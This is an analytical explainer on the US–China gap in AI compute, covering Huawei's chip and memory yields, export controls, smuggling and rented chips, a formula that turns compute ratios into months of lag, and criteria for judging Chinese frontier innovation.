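The Huawei chip's disadvantage depends on the task. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory. If those take up 40 gigabytes, a chip that reads 4 terabytes a second can produce at most 100 tokens a second for a single user, while Rubin can produce about 500. In training, or when serving many users at once, the chip does many calculations with each parameter it reads, so calculating speed matters more and the disadvantage approaches 20-fold.

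Huawei's best chip, the 950DT, has a TPP of about 8,000, half that of an H200. The H200s that Beijing left sitting in Hong Kong are therefore faster.

Huawei makes up for weak chips by linking thousands of them. It says it has put more than 1,000 of its Atlas 900 A3 systems into operation, and it has brought forward its next training chip, the 960DT, by nine months to early 2027. But large clusters need many chips, and Huawei also has trouble making enough of them.

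One reason is yield, the share of finished chips that work. SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes Huawei's processors, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, because the American and Dutch governments have blocked the sale since 2019. SMIC has to use older machines and more steps to print the same fine patterns, and every extra step is another chance for a defect. A simple textbook model gives

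$$\text{yield} = e^{-D A}$$

where $D$ is the number of defects per square centimeter and $A$ is the chip's area. For a chip of 6 square centimeters, 0.1 defects per square centimeter mean a yield of 55 percent, while 0.4 mean 9 percent. AI processors are large, so they suffer more from a given defect rate than phone chips do. Defects that slip through cause trouble later. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* noted in 2025 that Huawei's chips tended to have many defects, which makes large training runs harder, and that developers shared the supply out in small lots.

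Memory is probably the tighter limit at present. The Chinese company CXMT has started to make HBM3, which South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable. This memory is built in stacks of layers, and one bad layer ruins the stack. If a stack has eight layers and each has an 82 percent chance of surviving production, the stack works only about 20 percent of the time. According to 80,000 Hours, Chinese-made memory goes into only about 16 percent of Huawei's AI chips in 2026. For the rest, Huawei relies on stockpiled or smuggled memory or slower substitutes.

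The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* used a deliberately high assumption that Huawei would make 2 million AI chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Even then, Huawei's chips would provide only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Epoch AI puts Huawei below 4 percent in 2026 and at perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Huawei falls further behind in both forecasts because Nvidia's output is growing faster.

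Other figures make Chinese chips look dominant, such as the research firm TrendForce's forecast that Chinese suppliers will take nearly 80 percent of China's AI server market in 2026. Both sets of figures can be right, because a shortage of foreign chips keeps that market small, and market shares probably leave out most of the chips Chinese companies rent or smuggle, as well as the Nvidia chips they bought in earlier years.

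### Did Z.ai train GLM on Huawei chips?

Z.ai said that it trained GLM-Image, an image generator released in January 2026, entirely on Huawei chips. Some accounts say the same of its GLM models in general. If that were true of the flagship models, the American controls would matter much less to one of China's best labs. But when Z.ai released the language model GLM-5 in February 2026, it said that the model could run on chips from Huawei and several other Chinese makers. Running a model is much easier than training it, because it takes far fewer chips and a failure affects only one answer.

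Z.ai has more reason than most to use Huawei's chips, since BIS put it on a list of restricted buyers in January 2025. But Reuters reported that the rental rule could further delay GLM-5.5, which suggests that Z.ai doesn't rely on Huawei chips alone, because a rule about American chips abroad would hardly affect a lab that trained only on Huawei chips in China. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas data centers, so Z.ai may be less exposed to the rule than they are.

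Full training on Chinese chips has been rare. Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) reports that, of 22 notable models developed solely in China by 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips. More recently, according to ChinaTalk, the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese labs. The claim that the GLM language models were trained fully on Chinese chips therefore remains unconfirmed, and for GLM-5.5 it looks doubtful.

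### Where 16 to 1 comes from

80,000 Hours applies IFP's 16-to-1 ratio to all AI computing power. But ServerNews and Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, describe it as an advantage in training compute, and ChinaTalk describes it as the gap between top labs.

The 16-to-1 ratio can't be between the countries as a whole. If China has 4.6 million H100-equivalents, an American total 16 times as large would be about 74 million. Epoch AI's data show only about 20 million sold worldwide since 2022, and even if that figure is some months old, the current worldwide total can't be close to 74 million.

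Estimates for whole countries are much lower. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts the American share of the world's AI compute at 75 percent in 2024 and the Chinese share at 15. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, gives similar shares from Epoch AI and a tenfold American advantage in high-performance clusters from the research organization RAND. Most of the published ratios are compatible once one knows what each compares:

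| Ratio | What it compares |
|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | All AI compute in each country, 2024 and 2025 |
| 9 to 1 | Compute of the two countries, according to Parrack |
| 10 to 1 | High-performance clusters, 2025 |
| 11 to 1 | Compute available to each country if Washington tightens the controls, from a study that Anthropic cites |
| 16 to 1 | Training compute, 2026 |
| 31 to 1 | New compute in 2026 if no American chips reached China at all |
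| 50 to 1 | AI compute that each country makes |

The difference between 50 to 1 in production and 5 or 9 to 1 in use comes mainly from American chips that Chinese companies have bought, rented or smuggled. The national ratio could therefore change quickly if Washington enforced its new rule or Beijing let the H200s in. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong alone equal about 13 percent of IFP's estimate of what China has.

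The gap in computing power is wider between individual labs than between the two countries. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. All Chinese companies together now rent 1.2 million H100-equivalents for frontier work, roughly what Anthropic alone was using by the end of 2025. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have much more computing power than the startups, but they also need it for shopping, games and video.

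For single models, the difference can be larger still. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour, which implies 2.8 million chip-hours. Epoch AI's assumptions for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released two months later, imply between 86 and 396 million chip-hours, or 30 to 140 times as many. The two models weren't equally capable, so this ratio doesn't measure efficiency. The ChinaTalk estimate from demand implies that all AI training in China uses about 900 million chip-hours a year. GPT-4.5's final run alone would have used between a tenth and almost half of that.

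## Does a shortage of chips keep Chinese labs from keeping pace?

A Chinese lab with a sixteenth of an American lab's compute may be only months behind, because American labs had that little compute not long ago. The length of the lag depends on how fast compute and methods have been improving, and on how the lab uses its chips.

### Training, experiments and customers

A lab needs chips for the final training run of each model, for experiments and for serving users.

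A final training run that takes an American lab three months would take a Chinese lab with a sixteenth of the chips four years. No lab would wait that long, since one that starts later can use better chips and methods. Epoch AI thinks that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. In nine months, the Chinese lab would complete less than a fifth of the computation in the American run, so it would have to train a smaller model or use less data.

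A chip shortage also slows discovery. If each test takes two months, a lab with enough chips to test 20 ideas at once finishes in two months, while a lab that can run only two tests at a time needs 20 months. Qian adds that researchers in Chinese labs are less free to try new ideas, and that this makes it harder to recruit people who now work in the United States.

Serving users takes chips away from research, but it also brings in money to buy more. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. A lab can publish its model's parameters so that other companies can run the model on their own chips, but then those companies collect much of the revenue.

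Reinforcement learning and related techniques now take up more than half of the leading American labs' compute. In this kind of training, a model produces huge numbers of attempts at tasks, which is much the same work as serving users. Chips like Nvidia's H20 suit that work, so the shift should help Chinese labs a little.

### From a ratio of chips to a number of months

IFP's estimate of a 13-month lead from compute alone uses a single number for the growth of effective compute. Separating chips from methods is more informative. The formula below is this reference's own arithmetic, an illustration and not a forecast.

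Suppose that the training compute of American labs grows by a factor $g$ every year and the efficiency of their methods by a factor $e$. (Here $e$ is a rate of progress, not the constant 2.718.) If their effective compute is $C$ today, it was $C/(ge)^L$ a number of years $L$ ago. Chinese labs have $R$ times less compute, which grows at the same rate, and they use the methods that American labs had $d$ years ago. Their effective compute is therefore $C/(R\,e^d)$. The lag is the $L$ that makes the two equal:

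$$(ge)^L = R\,e^d \quad\Rightarrow\quad L = \frac{\ln R + d\,\ln e}{\ln(g\,e)}$$

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of how fast methods improve, from a little under threefold to about fourfold a year. If compute grows fivefold a year ($g = 5$), methods improve threefold ($e = 3$) and there is no delay in copying them, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. IFP's ratio of 16 to 1 then gives a lag of about 12 months, and a ratio of 4 to 1 gives about six. Each doubling of the American advantage adds about three months.

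The lag in months changes with the assumptions as follows:

| Assumptions | 16 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $g = 5$, $e = 3$, $d = 0$ | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| Compute grows 4-fold a year | 13 | 11 | 7 |
| Compute grows 6-fold a year | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| Methods improve 2.1-fold a year | 14 | 11 | 7 |
| Methods don't improve at all | 21 | 16 | 10 |
| Methods improve 60-fold a year | 6 | 5 | 3 |
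| Chinese labs copy methods six months late | 15 | 12 | 9 |

The lag hardly changes when the growth rate of compute varies within Epoch AI's range of uncertainty, from fourfold to sixfold. Slower growth lengthens the lag because both sides slow down, so Chinese labs take longer to reach the point where the Americans are. A delay in copying matters more. Epoch points out that even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would need a new training run, which might take three months. In the formula, that delay adds a little over one month to the lag.

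The rate at which methods improve makes the biggest difference. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the 2.1. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the 60, based on the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute. The 60 therefore measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Some of those models may have learned from the outputs of earlier ones, in which case the 60 includes distillation. It would be a mistake to treat the 60 as the rate at which the leaders' own methods improve and conclude from it that compute alone explains a six-month lag.

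### Why the measured lag is shorter

Epoch AI puts the average lag at seven months, and 80,000 Hours puts it at six and a half. The formula gives six and a half months if the American compute advantage is about 4.3 to 1. Chinese labs therefore do about as well as the formula would predict if they had nearly four times the compute that IFP's ratio gives them.

80,000 Hours makes a similar claim about distillation, which it compares to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. This isn't independent confirmation, because the fourfold figure follows from IFP's estimate that distillation closes about half the gap. In any formula of this kind, halving the lag is equivalent to taking the square root of the ratio, which reduces it from 16 to 4.

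Epoch AI instead looked at what distillation has done for particular models. For example, the open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its training also included other improvements, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold gain. Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it.

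The formula also fails when a new method needs little compute. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took a tenth as much training compute as OpenAI's o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative. Under the formula, a ratio of 10 to 1 implies a lag of ten months, but DeepSeek released R1 only 130 days after o1-preview. Teaching a strong model to reason took little compute, so DeepSeek's shortage of chips was less of an obstacle.

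Chips still matter, because following helps a lab less as it gets closer to the leader, and not at all once it reaches the front. So even if following is worth a fourfold increase in compute, having just over a quarter of the American total would not be enough for Chinese labs to take the lead, since at the front they would need the chips they are missing.

The formula also measures the delay caused by having less compute, whatever the reason for the shortage. Chan told Congress that Chinese labs lack capital as well as access to chips. If the ratio would have been 4 to 1 without export controls, because American companies are richer, then the controls would account for six of the 12 months. Nobody knows what the ratio would have been.

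### Have shortages delayed Chinese models?

Chinese developers say they are short of chips. In 2024, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, said at a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that the gap with the United States might be widening, TheWhiteBox reported. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying export-controlled American chips to China "huge, really huge".

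People at Chinese labs who complain of a chip shortage have an interest in doing so, because it excuses a weaker model and might persuade Washington to allow more sales. But their complaints contradict Chinese officials and state media, which according to Anthropic are the main Chinese voices calling the export controls futile. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and campaigns for tighter controls, while Nvidia has the opposite interest because it says it has lost the Chinese market to them. The labs' results are better evidence than any of these parties' statements.

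DeepSeek had to restrict access to its paid service after it released R1, presumably because it didn't have enough chips to meet demand. Wang Qi, a Tencent Cloud executive, suggested in 2025 that a shortage of advanced chips could slow AI adoption in China. But demand for DeepSeek had jumped suddenly. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* notes that DeepSeek's iPhone app overtook ChatGPT within a week of R1's release, and few small companies anywhere could have coped with that. American companies run short too. Amazon says it won't have enough computing power to meet its customers' demand this year or next. The restriction suggests that DeepSeek was short of chips, but it doesn't show how much of the shortage came from export controls.

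Many of China's AI chips seem to be idle. AI Frontiers cites media reports that up to 80 percent may be unused. It suggests that state-owned telecom companies bought many of them and ran their data centers badly, and that many medium-sized centers aren't stable enough to serve AI models. It also considers whether export controls made this worse by convincing officials that AI chips were important and convincing weaker firms that they should own some, though it calls the evidence weak. Labs such as DeepSeek or Moonshot can still be short of chips while many elsewhere in China go unused.

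The most direct report of a delay is a November 2026 Reuters story about Z.ai and Moonshot, which The Business Times carried. Its source partly blamed safeguards against distillation for the delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. The source said only that the new rental limits could delay the model further. Tom's Hardware cites Reuters for a stronger claim, that a lack of chips had already delayed Z.ai's releases.

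Z.ai's GLM-5.4 builds on a model with only 750 billion parameters, but the company says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. If that's true, better design has made up for a good deal of missing compute, but so far it is only the company's claim.

Moonshot is more exposed because it rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers. A person who knows its operations told Reuters that if Moonshot lost all overseas compute, it would expect the time between major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more, and that capacity inside China couldn't make up the difference. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then be delayed until around mid-2027. Moonshot is looking for chips in Europe, plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using theirs for training, and has reportedly scrapped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

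This is one unnamed person's forecast of a worst case. Still, Moonshot's search for chips in Europe is consistent with it, since a company with enough chips at home wouldn't need to look there. Losing access to chips can also set one lab back much further than the country as a whole. In IFP's forecast for the end of 2027, rented chips make up about a third of China's compute. Losing them all would add less than two months to the lag in the formula, but could delay Moonshot's next flagship model by half a year.

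### Do the controls fail, or even backfire?

AI Frontiers concluded in July 2025 that the restrictions on chipmaking equipment had severely held back China's chip industry, but that the lack of hardware had "not really" held back Chinese models. Critics of the controls have offered several explanations for this.

The simplest reason a chip shortage may not hold Chinese labs back is that US export controls leak. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* describes the flaws that let the H800 into China under the first rule as "specification errors". It also describes sanctioned Chinese companies that built bridges to neighboring buildings, where unsanctioned companies could legally own advanced chipmaking equipment. Until 2024, a shell company obtained over 2 million chips for Huawei from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. ChinaTalk estimates that these chips have the computing power of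 about 1 million H100s, more than a fifth of IFP's estimate of China's current total. Federal prosecutors have also charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

Leaks are at least as much a reason to enforce the controls better as to abandon them. The claim that controls backfire is more interesting, because if it's right, better enforcement would make things worse.

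Brendan Burke told Osmonbekov that scarcity had made Chinese labs more efficient, leading to their cheaper methods for long texts. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that after the export controls of October 2022, Chinese research put relatively more emphasis on techniques that save compute, such as compressing models and adjusting only a few of their parameters. The paper also tracked how often developers copied software projects related to language models in order to work on them. Around major American policy announcements, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States.

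The researchers rightly describe these as associations. OpenAI launched ChatGPT just weeks after the October 2022 rule, and Chinese developers then had good reason to adopt cheap, open models, with or without export controls. Copying a project is also a sign of interest in it rather than progress.

Even if scarcity did cause the shift, the controls would backfire only if the resulting methods helped Chinese labs more than the missing chips would have. A method that cuts the cost of one part of a model tenfold doesn't cut the cost of developing the whole model tenfold. American labs can also adopt whatever Chinese labs publish and run it on more chips. In Anthropic's view, better algorithms multiply the value of compute instead of replacing it.

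When Chinese companies can't buy Nvidia's chips, they have to buy Huawei's, which gives Huawei revenue and gets programmers used to its software. DeepSeek is already moving its code from CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, to Huawei's CANN. This is why Nvidia's Jensen Huang argues for selling China more chips.

Huang is right about the incentive, but demand is of little use to Huawei if it can't make the chips. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, testified that Huawei would produce only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while China had legally imported about a million of Nvidia's downgraded chips the year before. According to AI Frontiers, SMIC would probably now be the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, behind TSMC, if ASML had been able to sell its best machines to China in 2019. The case that controls backfire would be much stronger if Washington had banned only chip sales, because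 the ban on equipment sales keeps Huawei from meeting the demand that the chip ban creates. Anthropic adds that Beijing was already spending heavily on its chip industry years before the controls, so it would probably be trying to replace Nvidia anyway.

Supporters of the controls also argue that the many people who took DeepSeek's success in January 2025 as proof that the controls had failed judged them too early. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could sell in China until Washington closed that loophole in October 2023, and chips keep working for years after a company buys them. Epoch estimates that the largest data centers take about two years to build, so Chinese and American labs were still using facilities planned before the rules.

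Under the formula, the effect would appear slowly. If controls had halved the yearly growth of Chinese training compute, from fivefold to 2.5-fold, the American advantage would double every year, adding three months a year to the lag. The measurements are too uncertain for anyone to be sure of seeing a change after one year.

This defense can't last indefinitely. Washington closed the H800 loophole more than three years ago, so a large effect on models should have appeared by now, but the measured lag hasn't clearly grown. Supporters have to answer that smuggling, renting and distillation made up for the lost chips. That may be true, but then they are defending stricter controls than any that have been in force for long, and evidence about those is just starting to come in.

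People also disagree about what the controls are for. Hampton (2025), in *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips*, distinguishes keeping China behind the United States from keeping it from ever reaching certain capabilities. Chip controls can help with the first aim for as long as the American advantage lasts, but they can't achieve the second for long because methods keep improving. If Chinese compute stopped growing and methods improved threefold a year, Chinese labs would make up a 16-fold deficit in two and a half years and reach American labs' current level.

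### Will the gap grow?

Gundlach and colleagues give a reason to think that new methods favor whoever has the most compute. An earlier study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of that gain, Gundlach and colleagues replaced the modern components of a small transformer with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. The modern components they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten in total.

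The researchers then compared transformers with LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced, at several sizes. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the compute used for notable models in 2023, they estimated that the switch to transformers improved compute efficiency by a factor of 352. On a logarithmic scale, this switch and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88 percent of the gains they could reconstruct. Developers who trained only small models would have missed most of these gains.

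This matters for the lag because the formula assumes that methods improve for everyone, whatever their compute. In the extreme case where better methods help only those who also get more chips, Chinese labs couldn't use the passage of time to make up for their shortage. They would have to wait until they had as much compute as American labs have now, which at a ratio of 16 to 1 takes 21 months. (This is the row in the table where methods don't improve.)

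Chinese labs already train at a large scale, though. By Epoch's estimate, DeepSeek-R1 used about 300 times as much training compute as the 2023 level that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to, so DeepSeek already gets the full benefit of transformers. A chip shortage could still hold Chinese labs back if some future method helps only at a scale they can't reach. They might not recognize such a method, since it could look useless in a small experiment. Once an American lab had shown that it works, they would no longer have to discover it, but they would still need the chips to use it. Gundlach and colleagues also extrapolated a long way, since the largest model in their experiments had 29 million parameters, about a hundred-thousandth of what Z.ai plans for GLM-5.5.

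Automated research could favor American labs more strongly. If AI agents do the research, labs with more chips and better models have more and better researchers. Suppose this made American methods improve sixfold a year instead of threefold, while Chinese methods kept improving threefold. The lag wouldn't change for about a year, because Chinese labs would still be reaching levels that American labs had reached at the old pace. After that, it would grow by about two and a half months a year, unless Chinese labs copied the new methods.

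The public evidence for such a speedup is thin so far. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that people working on OpenAI's coding agent Codex merged code representing a very high effort on about 8 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 percent a year earlier. The same page summarizes Phil Trammell's argument that millions of virtual researchers might not help as much as expected, because someone has to divide the work and combine the results. If he's right, a lab with 16 times as many agents would do much less than 16 times as much research.

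The best evidence against a growing gap is SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*. It divides recent years into eras, each of which starts when a closed lab makes an advance, and finds that open models match the closed model that started each era in half the time they took in the previous one. This trend can't continue for long, because a lab can't catch up in less time than a training run takes. The comparison also uses only the first model of each era, and the leaders will have released better ones by the time open models match it. But the trend suggests that Chinese labs, which make most of the best open models, have become faster at copying, and that would offset some of their disadvantage in chips.

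Cheaper training also helps Chinese labs, although it helps American labs too. Epoch finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year since 2023. American labs may also find it harder to keep up their pace, because about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 came from longer runs, and on current trends frontier runs will reach the nine-month limit in about 2027.

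China will also make more chips, but the lag depends on whether its compute grows faster than America's. Before the new rental rule, IFP forecast that Chinese compute would grow about 1.9-fold by the end of 2027. If American compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which Epoch says the computing power of newly sold AI chips is growing worldwide, the formula adds about one month to the lag over that period, or about three months if China also loses all its rented chips. In April 2026, Epoch guessed that the gap was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, and that after that it would depend on export controls, smuggling and Chinese chip production, all of which are hard to predict.

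## What would count as China innovating beyond the frontier?

Hassabis's standard for Chinese labs is to invent something like a new transformer that gets beyond the frontier. That combines two different achievements, finding a new method and building a model that can do something no earlier model could. Google invented the transformer, but OpenAI's GPT-4 took the lead, mostly through the scale of its training. A Chinese lab with enough chips could likewise take the lead using only well-known methods. A lab without enough chips could stay six months behind even if it published the most important idea of the decade.

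Signs of China innovating in capability would therefore be a lasting lead or a Chinese lab being first to do something new. Innovation in methods would show in what rival labs adopt and, in the long run, in whether the whole field changes direction.

### A lasting lead

The clearest evidence would be a Chinese model ranking first on a broad index such as Epoch's, or on held-out benchmarks. But the lead has to be broad and lasting, as Moonshot's Kimi K3 illustrates.

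In July 2026, K3 ranked first on Arena's board for front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, expected further results to show K3 "at the top of the pack" (O'Brien, 2026, *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise*). By mid-October, K3 was 14th on the front-end board and 16th overall, according to *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Claude Opus 5.5 then led the front-end board and was 159 points ahead of K3, which implies that users would have preferred its work to K3's about 71 percent of the time.

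Breadth matters because there are so many rankings that a country can trail overall and still top one. Suppose Chinese models are slightly behind everywhere but, through luck or specialization, have a 1 in 20 chance of topping any given ranking. If the rankings are independent, Chinese models have about a 64 percent chance of topping at least one of 20. Rankings also differ on which American lab leads. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026), an investor's yearly survey of the field, had Anthropic first on the Artificial Analysis index and Google first on Arena.

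SuperCLUE, a Chinese ranking, also puts the best American model ahead of the best Chinese one, which suggests that the gap is not just a result of American testers choosing tests that suit American models. 快科技's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon came first in SuperCLUE's November 2026 results with 73.62 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 61.46.

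For a lead to count, Chinese models, whether from one lab or several, should stay in first place until Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each released a new flagship. Requiring one model to lead for a year would be too strict, because no model since GPT-4 has topped Epoch's index for even four months.

Even a lead that met this condition wouldn't show how the Chinese lab got it. The lab might have bought more chips, or American labs might be holding back finished models, in which case the Chinese model would be ahead only of what the public can use.

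### A new kind of capability

A lab can also be first at one thing without leading overall. American examples are o1-preview's long reasoning and Mythos Preview's end-to-end cyberattacks. To count as a Chinese first, a capability would need a dated release and a result that independent testers could reproduce.

It's hard to say what counts as a new kind of capability, though, because most capabilities improve gradually. Suppose four developers release models one after another, and the models complete a difficult task in 2, 15, 40 and 70 percent of attempts. The 2 percent model did it first, but the 70 percent model is the first that anyone would rely on. Each developer can choose a threshold that makes its own model the first to succeed, unless someone fixes the task and the required success rate beforehand.

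Unreleased models also make it harder to judge whether China has moved ahead. If a Chinese lab released a model with abilities like those of OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model, it would be the first to make such a model public, but OpenAI would have built one earlier.

Some firsts are about price. Neowin credits DeepSeek-R1 with giving free users a reasoning model before any American or European company did, although Google had let people try an experimental one for free the month before. Even if Neowin were right, DeepSeek would only have been the first to give away a capability that OpenAI had introduced.

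### A method that American labs adopt

If Anthropic, OpenAI or Google built a Chinese method into its best models, that method would be hard to dismiss as a copy. These companies can use any idea they like, and a bad choice could waste a very expensive training run. Their adoption of a method is therefore better evidence of its value than citations or press coverage.

Outsiders can rarely tell whether American labs have adopted a Chinese method, because the labs now keep most of their methods secret. Every leading American model could use one without anyone outside the labs knowing.

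This secrecy distorts the record of who borrows from whom. Chinese labs publish papers and model parameters, so outsiders can list the American ideas in them, but they can't check Claude or GPT-6 for Chinese ideas. Ideas would therefore seem to flow from America to China even if each country borrowed equally from the other. But Chinese labs may also get credit for inventing a method that an American lab found a year earlier and kept secret.

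The open-weight models released by OpenAI, Google and Nvidia offer some indirect evidence of whether American labs use Chinese methods, because researchers can inspect their designs. A Chinese method in one of these models would show that the company's engineers know it and think it worth using, though the company's flagship model may work differently. The absence of a method would prove less, because a lab with plenty of chips may not bother with a method that reduces how many it needs.

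### A new direction for the field

The transformer changed what nearly everyone in AI worked on. Before 2017, the best language programs were mostly recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and keep a running summary. They must finish each word before starting the next, so they make poor use of chips that can do thousands of calculations at once. What they read early on also tends to fade from the summary. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017), a paper from Google, introduced the transformer, which doesn't use a running summary. A transformer compares the words of a passage directly with each other to work out how much each one matters for interpreting the others, a step called attention. In training, it can process all the words at the same time, which made it practical to train far larger models on far more text.

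The paper presented a system for machine translation, and few people could have predicted from it what followed. The system beat the best earlier English-to-German results by over two points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches human ones. OpenAI's first GPT model came a year later, and ChatGPT more than five years later. The spread of attention-based networks from language to images was still a forecast in Benaich's 2020 survey, according to State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026). One reason for the delay is that the transformer's advantage over older designs grows with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, so models small enough to train in 2017 showed little of it.

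Judging research by its influence therefore takes years. A Chinese paper from 2025 may already contain an advance as important as the transformer, and we might not know until 2030. Quick judgments can also overrate results. The survey predicted in 2018 that a lab in China would make "a significant research breakthrough", and counted the prediction as correct a year later. It cited a Chinese win in the ActivityNet video-understanding contest and a system that trained an image-recognition model in four minutes, neither of which was a turning point for the field.

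The standard is also so high that we can learn little from a failure to meet it. Suppose that an idea as important as the transformer appears once every ten years on average, and that Chinese labs do a third of the world's AI research and are exactly as inventive as everyone else. The chance that none of these ideas came from China in the nine years after 2017 is $e^{-0.3}$, or about 74 percent. If ten advances had met a lower standard, the chance that none was Chinese would be $(2/3)^{10}$, or less than 2 percent. The lack of a Chinese idea as important as the transformer is therefore weak evidence for Hassabis's view that Chinese labs have the wrong mindset, and OpenAI and Anthropic arguably haven't produced one either.

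### Whose invention is it?

In December 2015, Kaiming He and three colleagues at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing published *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, which introduced a design called ResNet. They had noticed something odd about networks with many layers. A network with 56 layers made more mistakes than one with 20, even on the pictures it had trained on. This shouldn't happen, since the extra layers could simply pass their input along unchanged. But ordinary layers turn out to find it hard to learn to do nothing. The researchers added a shortcut around every few layers:

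$$y = x + F(x)$$

Here $x$ is the input to the layers, $F(x)$ is what they compute, and $y$ is the output. Layers with nothing useful to add only need to make $F(x)$ zero, and $x$ passes through unchanged. With these shortcuts, the researchers trained a 152-layer network and won that year's ImageNet image recognition competition.

ResNet easily passes the test of influence. Most large neural networks now use shortcuts like ResNet's, including the transformer, which has one around each attention step. The transformer, Hassabis's example of what China hasn't yet done, therefore contains a part that researchers invented in Beijing.

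Whether ResNet counts as a Chinese innovation depends on the criteria. Four researchers who had studied at Chinese universities developed it at a laboratory in China, but their employer was American. Kaiming He later moved to Facebook, while the other three went to Chinese companies.

Forecasters have had to write rules for cases like this. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In the next 12 months, will a Large Language Model built by* (2024) counts an organization as Chinese if it has its headquarters in mainland China, does most of its language-model work there, or is at least half Chinese-owned. Microsoft meets none of these conditions, but the rules also count a model that a foreign company develops mainly through a Chinese subsidiary, which would presumably make ResNet Chinese. *will a chinese company have the best ai model by december 31*, a question on the betting site Polymarket, instead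 requires a Chinese company to own the model, so ResNet is American under that rule.

Counting by nationality would be worse, because China would get credit for much of what American labs invent. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that people of Chinese origin made up 35.7 percent of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025. Of those who had worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 percent were still there six years later.

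The employer matters most for Hassabis's claim because he was talking about how labs approach research. ResNet shows that researchers in Beijing can produce ideas that change the field, but not that a Chinese company would have given them the freedom to do so.

A reasonable standard also can't exclude innovations that have foreign precursors. Researchers in Switzerland published a similar kind of shortcut, called highway networks, a few months before ResNet. The transformer combined the shortcuts developed in Beijing with a form of attention that researchers in Montreal had described in 2014. Its novelty was that it worked without the recurrent network that earlier systems had relied on.

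### Should cost, open weights or video count?

Like Chan, Osaji thinks China prioritizes cheap models that spread widely. In *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (2026), he argues that the dominant AI power may not be the one with the most powerful model. On this view, a lead in cost or adoption should count as moving ahead.

Usage figures give the argument some support. *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, reports usage on OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many companies' models. In the week of August 3, Chinese models processed 34.25 trillion tokens and American models 9.17 trillion. But counting tokens favors cheap models. If the American tokens cost ten times as much on average, American companies still received nearly three-quarters of the money. The figures also leave out usage that companies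 buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Qian takes the opposite view, because she regards such advantages as separate from frontier capability. She is right on this question, since a cheap model that trails by six months is not beyond the frontier.

Using less computation can still be evidence of a new method. If a lab matches last year's best model with a tenth of the computation, it has probably found one, and other labs may want it. A low price is weaker evidence, since a company can also cut prices by accepting losses or with state support. Publishing a model's parameters isn't an invention in either sense, because OpenAI could publish GPT-6's without developing anything new.

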